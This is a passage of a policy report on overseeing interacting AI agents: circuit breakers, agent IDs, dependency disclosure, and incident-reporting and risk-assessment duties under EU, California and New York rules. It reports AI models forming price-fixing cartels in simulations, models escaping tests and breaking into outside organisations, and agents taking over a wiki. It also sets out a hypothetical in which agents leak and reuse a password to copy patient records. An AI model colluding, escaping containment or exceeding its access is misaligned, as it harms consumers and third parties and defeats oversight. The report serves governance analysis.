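No company can see everything that deployed agents do. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use by many deployers, but can't see agents that run on a rival's model. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a customer uses, but may have promised not to look at what the customer does with it. A marketplace sees agents from every deployer, but only while they are on its site. Combining these records would mean sharing customers' private data and companies' commercial secrets. It could also make it easier for sellers to collude, one of the harms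 that monitoring is meant to detect, if the shared data included current prices.

Stock markets show how long it can take to get a complete view. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the industry to build an audit trail that follows each order across exchanges and brokers. Brokers began reporting to it eight years later, in 2020, even though one regulator had authority over all the exchanges and brokers. No regulator has comparable authority over AI agents.

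A less ambitious system might be possible sooner. Chan and colleagues describe a US programme for futures markets that collects identifiable information only on traders above a certain size, so that the regulator can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents could cover deployers whose agents spend more than a set amount per day. It would miss harm from many small deployers acting alike, but avoid collecting data on every household's shopping.

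### How to stop agents, and what false alarms cost

Because agents can do a lot of damage before a person reads the first alert, the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo asks for automatic containment. Hammond and colleagues suggest stock-market circuit breakers as a possible model. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Much shorter pauses can work when the traders are computers. During the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover shortly afterwards.

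The marketplace would have to choose what its circuit breaker for agents measures, how large a change triggers a halt, which agents to stop and how to restart. Suppose it usually receives 200 orders a minute from agents and rarely more than 400. It could stop accepting agents' orders for ten minutes whenever the count for one minute passes 1,000. It should then let agents back in gradually, because the delayed orders could otherwise arrive together and trigger another halt.

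Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, so that a service can shut out agents while people continue to use it. IDs would make it possible to stop only purchaser-4, for example. A developer could instead suspend the underlying model, which would stop its agents on every site at once. But this would cause a correlated failure, because every other product that depends on the hosted model would also stop, including those working properly.

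False alarms can make a breaker expensive even if each check is very reliable. If a breaker checks orders once a minute and trips by mistake in 0.1% of normal minutes, it will cause about 43 false halts a month. If agents spend $10 million a day on the marketplace, evenly spread, each ten-minute halt interrupts about $69,000 of sales, and 43 halts interrupt about $3 million. Most buyers will probably come back, but if a tenth of them don't, the sellers lose $300,000 of sales a month, or $36 million over ten years. That loss might be worth accepting to stop a serious incident every few months, but probably not to stop one small incident in a decade. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the breaker would also miss smaller incidents and react later to large ones.

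A badly designed breaker can also cause the panic it is supposed to stop. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a breaker that closed its stock market for the day if prices fell 7%. It closed the market twice in four trading days, and the regulator suspended it that week. One likely reason for the closures is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Agents that knew a marketplace's threshold might likewise rush to place their orders, and someone who wanted to disrupt the marketplace could try to trigger a halt.

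Rate limits slow agents down without stopping them. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, limiting each program to one request a second instead of 30 would have cut the traffic by about 97%. But the 5,000 stock-checking agents could still overwhelm the shop even if each stayed within its own limit, so the shop also needs a limit on total requests and a fair way to share it.

Another option is for the agent to ask a person before each important action. This works if the questions are rare and clear. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An office manager who saw a bill for 20 chairs at $3,200 might well have approved it.

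A harmful action that nobody stops in time may still be reversible. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree in advance to void a deal between their agents if a neutral monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other.

Reversal has drawbacks. Sellers can't plan properly if orders may be reversed later, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect someone else to undo mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for this protection like insurance, with a premium or an excess, so that careless users bear some of the loss. Physical harm and the disclosure of a secret can't be undone. Reversals also become harder as agents build on one another's actions. For example, if the shop has already paid an insurer for the warranty, cancelling the sale only moves the loss to the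 shop.

Someone also has to decide which transactions to reverse. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those just before it, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. A marketplace for agents would do better to publish its rule for reversals in advance.

### Privacy, missing IDs and agents that nobody hosts

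If an agent does someone's shopping, answers their email and books their medical appointments, its log records much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs could let companies track agents across services, much as companies use cookies to track people across websites. Advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence particular agents, and governments could force deployers to name their users.

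Giving an agent a new ID for every task would make it harder to track, but would also prevent it from building a reputation. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies whether agents' identity information should be fixed or change from task to task. The best answer may depend on the stakes. A sales agent that makes thousands of deals should probably keep one ID, while an agent looking up a medical question may not need any. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, focused on uses such as large payments and contacting people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

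Forged IDs could be worse than none if people trusted them too much. An innocent user might have to explain why an agent with their ID sent a million spam messages, and might not have the expertise to show that the ID system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

Agents without IDs are a more immediate problem. A service could slow down any agent that doesn't present an ID, but first it has to recognise that the visitor is an agent. NIST notes that companies may struggle to recognise agents when consumers share their passwords with them. The puzzles that websites use to tell people from software are already unreliable, and will probably become more so as agents learn to behave more like people.

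Agents built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may have no deployer except their user, so nobody else can attach an ID, keep a log or switch the agent off. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service that issues IDs automatically, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which does the same for the certificates that secure websites. This would keep services open to people who run their own agents. But such an ID would show little more than that the agent is still controlled by the same person. Cloud providers could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they keep logs and use IDs, though this wouldn't reach agents on people's own machines.

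The services these agents use can still partly control them. An agent buying chairs, for example, needs a marketplace and a payment company, and either can refuse the agent, slow it down or reverse the sale, whichever model it runs on. Controls at services therefore cover more agents than controls at developers, but they fail when agents deal directly with one another and don't need any service that would refuse them.

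Strict controls at the services can also limit users' choices. If marketplaces and banks accept only agents from a few approved deployers, users will have to choose one of those deployers, whatever its prices or privacy practices. A company that controls a communication protocol could gain similar power, because agents need a common protocol to work together and switching becomes harder as more of them adopt it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that relies on advertising revenue and prefers a protocol that makes advertisements hard for agents to block. Hammond and colleagues recommend minimum standards for interoperability, so that customers can leave one provider without losing access to everyone else's agents.

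### What existed by late 2026

Companies have moved fastest on protocols. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents could work with one another. In 2025, both companies handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. This reduces the risk that one company will change a protocol to suit itself, although large companies can still influence a shared project by doing most of the work. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth, an existing standard for granting access, so it can establish what an agent may do on a particular service, but it doesn't give the agent an identity that every service recognises.

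Payment companies have also acted quickly, since they lose money when they can't tell an authorised purchase from fraud. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed records of what a user has authorised. In the office example, a record listing only 20 chairs would have given the manager strong evidence against the warranty, while one giving only the $3,500 limit would have made the charge look legitimate.

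On the wider web, the internet company Cloudflare has promoted Web Bot Auth, under which agents sign their requests so that a website can verify who operates them. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer will identify an agent's operator but not establish whether the site should admit the agent. The furniture shop illustrates her point, because its agent could have had a valid ID.

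Security and identity companies are trying to link an agent's identity to what it is allowed to do. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names several that are working on ways to verify agents and obtain human approval, including the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, and GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. NIST says the work by FIDO and similar bodies to link agents to their users is still at an early stage. Nvidia has launched a platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring by hardware, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). An organisation can use tools like these to restrain its own agents, but not to see what other organisations' or people's agents are doing.

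Singapore's government published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, keep people accountable for them and continue monitoring the agents after deployment. The framework is voluntary and addresses individual organisations that deploy agents, so it doesn't create a body to monitor agents across organisations.

The US government is still working out its standards. NIST's February concept paper proposed a demonstration project on how to identify agents, control their access and link their actions to the people who authorised them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST followed up with its August post on bad habits such as password sharing and, in late October, with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity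 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November the demonstration project was still only planned. Federal agencies also have no unified system for identifying their own agents, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The NIST project's main limitation is its scope. Booth and colleagues restrict the first phase to agents inside organisations, where they are easier to see and control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible start, because companies can apply existing standards there immediately. But the office's agent and the shop's agent are external to each other, so the first phase would not cover their deal.

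Most of this activity fits Hammond and colleagues' prediction that companies would put usefulness ahead of monitoring. The protocols let agents do more, and the payment schemes make shops willing to sell to them. None of the schemes described here combines records from different platforms to look for collusion, spreading errors or surges, and none can stop agents on several platforms at once.

Payment fraud is a partial exception to this prediction. Card networks have long looked for suspicious patterns across millions of shops, because banks and shops bear much of the cost of fraud. They have much less reason to look for sellers' agents that keep prices high, since shoppers pay those prices. Companies will probably extend their monitoring to agents wherever they would otherwise pay for the damage, and governments would have to fund or require the rest. *The Role of Governments in Increasing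 Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended that governments support standards for agent identifiers early and work with developers to study how agents behave in use. So far, governments have done more on identifiers than on monitoring.

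## What should developers disclose about interactions, and what must they disclose now?

As long as nobody monitors agents across companies, regulators and customers depend on what each company discloses. System cards describe one model or product at a time, so Hammond and colleagues propose adding ecosystem graphs, which show what different products share, and reward reports, which cover agents that keep learning after release.

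### Which services could fail together

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps datasets, models and applications, with links showing which depend on which. Some links are technical (the search engine Bing relied on GPT-4) and others are commercial (Microsoft relied on OpenAI). By March 2023, the map had 262 entries from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links.

Here is a made-up example, written as a table, in which five services depend on the same model, M.

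| Service | Main model | Backup model | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent for offices | M | None | The shop's sales agent |
| Sales agent for a furniture shop | M | N | Purchasing agents |
| Fraud checker at a payment company | M | None | Payments made by the purchasing agent |
| Delivery planner | M | N | Orders from the sales agent |
| Complaints agent for the shop | M | None | Buyers and their agents |

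If M goes offline, the three services without a backup stop, and the other two switch to N. If M stays online but has a flaw, such as obeying instructions hidden in product pages, nothing triggers a switch and all five remain exposed. A regulator who hears about the flaw would know which five companies to call. The regulator would also see that the fraud checker runs on the same model as the agent whose payments it checks, so the same attack might work on both.

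The graph also changes the estimated likelihood of the services failing together. Suppose each service fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all five fail on the same day about once in 27 million years. If every failure comes from M, all five fail together three or four days a year. Each company's records would look the same in both cases, so a regulator who received them separately, without dates, couldn't tell whether the failures were independent or came from M.

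A dependency graph shows which services are exposed to a fault, but not which will fail. One deployer may have added a safeguard that blocks the hidden instructions, and another may use an older version of M without the flaw. The graph also lacks the information in the last column of the table. Two agents can harm each other without sharing a model, so a regulator interested in interactions would need to know which agents deal with one another as well as what they run on.

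Developers already have part of this information because they know which companies pay for their models, but they often know less about what those companies build. For example, the business-software company HubSpot lets its customers create agents that run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI knows HubSpot is a customer but may not know what each of those agents does.

### Agents that keep learning

Developers have long used model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results, and datasheets, which describe the data. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues for a third document describing what a system is designed to maximise. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour according to a score called the reward. A badly chosen reward can produce harmful behaviour even if the data and the model are sound. Gilbert and colleagues developed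 the idea in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Developers are meant to update the document as the system changes.

The German petrol-pricing software is a good candidate for a reward report. The report could state that the software maximises a station's profit and observes rivals' prices, and say how often it adjusts its own. It could also list results that should prompt a review, such as margins that rise after a competitor adopts similar software. With such a report, regulators might have looked for collusion sooner. But they couldn't have known from the stated goal alone whether the software would learn to undercut its rivals or to match them. They would still have needed tests with several sellers, or data from real markets.

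A reward report could also help with a model that stops learning before release. Anthropic traced the cartels its models formed in the vending simulation partly to training in business skills. A report on what that training rewarded might have led someone to ask whether price-fixing earned a higher score.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Hammond and colleagues write that regulation can "incentivise or mandate" new documentation. They don't draft a duty, which would have to specify who files, for which products, how often and who may read the result. They also don't specify what a disclosure about interactions should contain. Judging by the failures that tests have found so far, it would need at least the following:

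- Dependencies: the model and its version, any backup, and the tools and data that the agent shares with other products.
- Expected contacts: the kinds of agents it will meet, who runs them and how they communicate.
- Tests: the partners, goals and channels, the number of runs, the comparison with a single agent, and results for both the group and its members.
- Known failures: what went wrong, how often, and what the developer changed.
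- Powers: what the agent can spend, sign, alter or delete without asking a person.
- Contact details: how others can recognise the agent, whom to alert, and how quickly the operator can stop it.
- Changes: any updates to the model, instructions or tools since the tests.

A developer that has run no interaction tests should have to say so. This would take almost no effort, and readers could then tell whether tests were never run or were run but not disclosed.

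One company can't always supply everything on the list. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that companies often control only some of an agent's parts. The operator of a platform like HubSpot's can't foresee every use, and the business that sets up the agent can't inspect the underlying model. A workable duty would therefore require the developer to disclose information about the model, and the deployer to disclose what the agent can do, what it interacts with and how it has changed.

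### What agent makers disclose voluntarily

The Index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and records the public information found on eight safety topics for each. Nothing was found for 135 of the 240 entries. Gaps were most common for business agents (66% of entries), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat assistants (44%).

Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. The other agents had no safety document of their own, although some developers had published one for the underlying model.

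Only seven of the 30 agents had stable, published technical details that let a website verify their traffic, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. An operator who wanted to warn its own agent about a particular outside agent would often have had no reliable way to recognise it.

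Disclosure varied a lot. Claude Code had public information on all eight safety topics, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it on only one. The Index also records which models agents rely on, which makes it a small ecosystem graph. Almost all 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This concentration is risky, but it also means testing a few models covers much of the market.

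The compilers used only public information and did not test the agents, so a blank field doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies may also tell business customers more in private, but that doesn't help outsiders whose agents interact with the product. Staufer and colleagues reasonably conclude that voluntary reporting has fallen short. Their figures predate the laws that took effect in 2026, so disclosure may have improved since.

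### What the EU Code requires

The main European rules for frontier developers are in the AI Act. Developers can show they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to developers of the most capable models whether they sign or not. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

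The EU Code requires something close to one piece of an ecosystem graph. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how their model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another, and give it to the AI Office on request. They only have to include what they know. The AI Office could request these descriptions from several developers and look for shared components, but the Code doesn't require developers to describe how one company's agents interact with another's.

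Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

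The duty applies even if the model contributed only indirectly, or if the developer only has good reason to suspect that it contributed. This suits multi-agent incidents, where the agent that starts the problem may not be the one that causes the harm. The first report must cover the chain of events, the harm and the victims as far as the developer knows them. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must give the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

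Developers don't have to file incident reports for near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If two agents nearly cause a breach, the AI Office would see it in an incident report only if a developer later linked it to a serious incident. This loses useful warnings, because near misses usually outnumber disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the EU Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the list above except cybersecurity breaches, and the EU Code gives that definition priority if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the other harms.

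OpenAI has nevertheless reported at least one incident that it may not have been required to report. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the event didn't clearly meet the Act's threshold. He thinks the EU Code made reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission disclosed when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it was prompt.

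How far the Act covers models that are still being tested is also disputed. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped tests and broke into outside organisations, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. It had found the documents that the companies voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents. But the reporting commitment in the EU Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, which seems to include testing.

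### What California and New York require

Two American states have reporting laws for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026, when the governor signed the changes, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

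| | EU Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
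| What the report must contain | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model's role, responses; later, root cause and patterns | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items as California |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

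Both states define a reportable incident very narrowly, so New York's rule is less strict compared with Europe's than its deadline suggests. The states use the same four triggers. The first two are death or bodily injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The fourth trigger requires no victims and applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

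Many multi-agent failures would fall below these thresholds. A pricing cartel could cost shoppers hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering a report. If a thousand agents each caused $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but developers might not have to report it unless it counted as a single incident.

Under California's law, harm that a model causes together with other software can count as a catastrophic risk only if the model materially contributed to it. New York's law uses the same wording. This limit is sensible for a model that played a trivial part, but when two agents are involved, it gives each developer a reason to describe its own agent's part as trivial.

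### One breach, two developers

Suppose agents made by developers A and B work for two suppliers of a German hospital group. A's agent finds an administrator's password while trying to fix a failed delivery, and posts it in a workspace the suppliers share. B's agent, which is looking for a missing invoice, uses the password and copies a million patients' records to a public server. Nobody is injured, and the damage comes to $40 million. Both agents run on frontier models, and both developers have signed the EU Code.

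A learns of its agent's part on 1 March 2027. B's monitoring is worse, and B finds out on 20 March.

In Europe, both developers must report to the AI Office, including A, whose agent contributed to the breach but copied nothing. A cyber breach has a five-day deadline, so A must report by 6 March and B by 25 March. This breach would probably count as a serious incident, since stealing medical records may well violate obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under European data-protection law, the hospital group would normally also have 72 hours to tell its data-protection authority, but it might not know which models were involved.

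In California and New York, neither developer has to report anything, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and neither agent deceived its developer.

Now suppose the breach caused $1.2 billion in damage, both developers knew this when they learned of their agents' roles, and the breach counts as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If both contributions were material, the following deadlines would apply.

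| Recipient | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 March | 23 March |
| EU AI Office | 6 March | 25 March |
| California | 16 March | 4 April |

The AI Office could have A's report for 19 days before receiving B's. A could explain how the password got into the workspace but might not know who used it. None of these rules requires A to warn B, though A could do so voluntarily, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. A warning on 1 March might have led B to find the records on the public server almost three weeks sooner.

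Nobody has a clear duty to combine the two reports. The AI Office is in the best position to combine them, because it would receive both, and each would include a chain of events. But the EU Code doesn't provide for a shared incident number or a joint investigation. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to other agencies, including the federal government. New York's office also decides what to share. Officials would therefore get a national or international picture of the breach only if they noticed that six reports, from two companies to three authorities, described the same event.

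The rules also give B an advantage for monitoring poorly, since the reporting period starts only when a developer knows something about an incident. The EU Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to consider ways of looking for incidents, review news reports and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a channel for reporting problems. In New York, the period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so B couldn't postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion that one had.

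A bigger gap is that the two state laws require frontier developers to report, but not deployers. The suppliers that run the agents may hold the logs that explain the breach, and if they don't report it, both developers could remain unaware of it. It would be better if the reporting form included the IDs of any other agents involved, and if the rules required each developer to notify the others and required one authority to match the reports.

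### Secrecy, security and paperwork

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. An ecosystem graph with names would show companies who their rivals' customers are, and it would show attackers which model to target to disrupt the most services. A detailed account of how two agents fail together could help attackers cause the same failure until somebody fixes the problem.

These arguments support limiting who sees the information, which existing laws already do. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They also let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish. Developers who do this must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, explain what kind of information they removed and why. Developers could similarly give regulators a complete ecosystem graph and publish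 only totals, such as how many fraud checkers run on each model.

Confidentiality keeps other companies from hearing about problems they could otherwise fix. California will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries of incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. A summary might include three cyberattacks but not the fact that purchasing agents had used passwords left by other agents. Authorities could send that technical detail privately to developers and large deployers well before the annual summary, without naming the companies involved.

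Paperwork is a weaker objection for frontier developers. If an interaction disclosure for each major model takes 200 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000, about 3% of the $880,000 for the illustrative plan to test one model in groups of four. The same 200 hours would be a burden for a ten-person company that builds one agent on somebody else's model, and many of its answers would repeat the model developer's. It would make sense to exempt small deployers unless their agents handle large payments or sensitive records.

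Incident reports could also overwhelm the authorities if the reporting threshold were too low. If agents from different companies interacted 10 million times a day and one interaction in 10,000 went slightly wrong, developers would file 1,000 full reports a day. Few offices could investigate them all, and serious incidents would be easy to miss. Developers could instead file full reports only for serious harm and send monthly counts of minor failures and near misses, sorted by type and by the models involved. If one count rose suddenly, the authority would have reason to ask for the logs.

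## Does any law make developers assess the risks of interaction?

A developer that doesn't assess interaction risks will have little to disclose about them. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this assessment, but it doesn't require it of every signatory. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) called the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge these risks.

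### Possible sources and required risks

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use those models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the full text of the EU Code's safety chapter, breaks this duty into steps and attaches several lists.

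One list gives features of a model or its surroundings that could be sources of systemic risk. It includes collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems, as well as interactions with them in general. The first three are also the failure modes that Hammond and colleagues had described a few months earlier.

A separate list gives the four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
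- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Interaction between agents isn't on this list, so a signatory has to assess whether its model would join a price-fixing cartel only if its own analysis identifies cartels as a systemic risk. Every signatory must assess whether its model could help with a major cyberattack, because that risk is on the list.

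### How a cartel could drop out of the assessment

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that, like Claude Fable 5, often fixes prices in business simulations. Under the Code, the developer starts by listing risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives economic security as an example, so price-fixing could go on the list.

The developer then checks whether each risk meets the legal definition. Cartels could be excluded at this step, because the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. The German petrol stations' pricing software was much simpler than a language model, but it appears to have learned to collude. A developer could reasonably argue that price-fixing therefore isn't specific to advanced models. The AI Office could reply that an advanced agent, unlike pricing software, can negotiate a secret agreement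 by email in any market it enters. The developer judges this first, and the AI Office sees the reasoning later, in the report that signatories must file for each model.

If cartels remain among the risks to be assessed, the developer writes scenarios for how they might arise. It decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be, so it could describe copies of its own model colluding and leave out agents from other companies.

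The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. They must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and the software around it. The developer works out that use from the products it has planned and those it knows to use similar models. A rival's sales agent on a marketplace isn't part of any of these products. The developer could therefore test its model against copies of itself or scripted sellers and argue that it had followed the Code. The Code also requires external validity, but a developer may be able to show it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

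Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally by using measurable tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider what a model tends to do. The Code classes collusion as a tendency, so tiers based only on ability could put Fable 5 in the same tier as Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 formed cartels more often. For risks outside the four required ones, the developer can use other criteria, such as a maximum rate of collusion, if tiers are unsuitable, but it sets that limit itself.

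A risk that gets through all these steps can affect whether signatories release a model. They may release it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise they must restrict it, add safeguards or withhold it.

The Code also lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a given risk if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one. A model qualifies if it scores no higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks, and the developer foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer that has never tested how its models interact is unlikely to know of such a difference.

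A cyberattack split between two models is harder to leave out, because cyberattacks are among the four required risks. The Code also says that tests must match the abilities of the attackers in the developer's scenarios. Jones and colleagues have shown that attackers can gain by combining models. If a developer's scenarios include this kind of attack, it would struggle to argue that testing its model alone met the requirement.

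The AI Office could close part of the gap without changing the Code. When signatories compile their list of risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, so a public notice about cartels between agents would make that risk difficult to ignore. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026, but it covered loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz note that European standards bodies are also working on standards to replace the Code by 2027. These could add interaction to the required risks.

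Outsiders can't easily check whether signatories have assessed interaction risks, because a developer may do so without publishing anything about it. Signatories send the full report on each model to the AI Office, and have to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic's August experiments provide much of the evidence that an assessment of interaction risks would need, but don't include a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

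### What the Commission has enforced so far

The European Commission's page on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI aren't on the list. If the AI Act covers their models, developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with it.

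Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. The AI Office could therefore find a signatory's assessment inadequate because it ignored other agents. But interaction doesn't seem to be an early priority. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists only the Code's four required risks and threats to fundamental rights as examples of large-scale harm.

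The Commission's first requests for information also focused on other subjects. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests dealt with issues such as security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Monitoring could reveal harmful interactions, but none of these subjects is specifically about how agents affect one another.

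As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic over their agents' break-ins at outside organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, said an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If that model was never on the market, OpenAI can argue that the Act's duties for developers didn't apply to it.

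Lawyers disagree about how far this argument goes. The law firm Weil says in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally doesn't cover a model used only inside a company, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act's scope.

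Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, proposes a way to reconcile the Act's provisions. The Act would not cover research and testing done before a company starts using a model internally. It would apply once the company uses the model for its own work, unless the model was developed and deployed solely for scientific research. For example, the Act would cover a model that staff both test and use to handle customer complaints, but not one they have only tested. Pistillo acknowledges that the question is still open.

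The exemption is less useful to a developer that later sells the model. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so they couldn't leave out a dangerous interaction just because it happened in a test before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiries told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

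The outcome matters for interaction tests because the most realistic ones give agents working tools and real partners. If the exemption covers all testing, the Act might not apply to a developer whose experimental agents harmed outsiders during such a test. If it doesn't, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their tests, possibly by replacing real partners with simulated ones, which would make the tests safer but less realistic.

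### What the American laws would count

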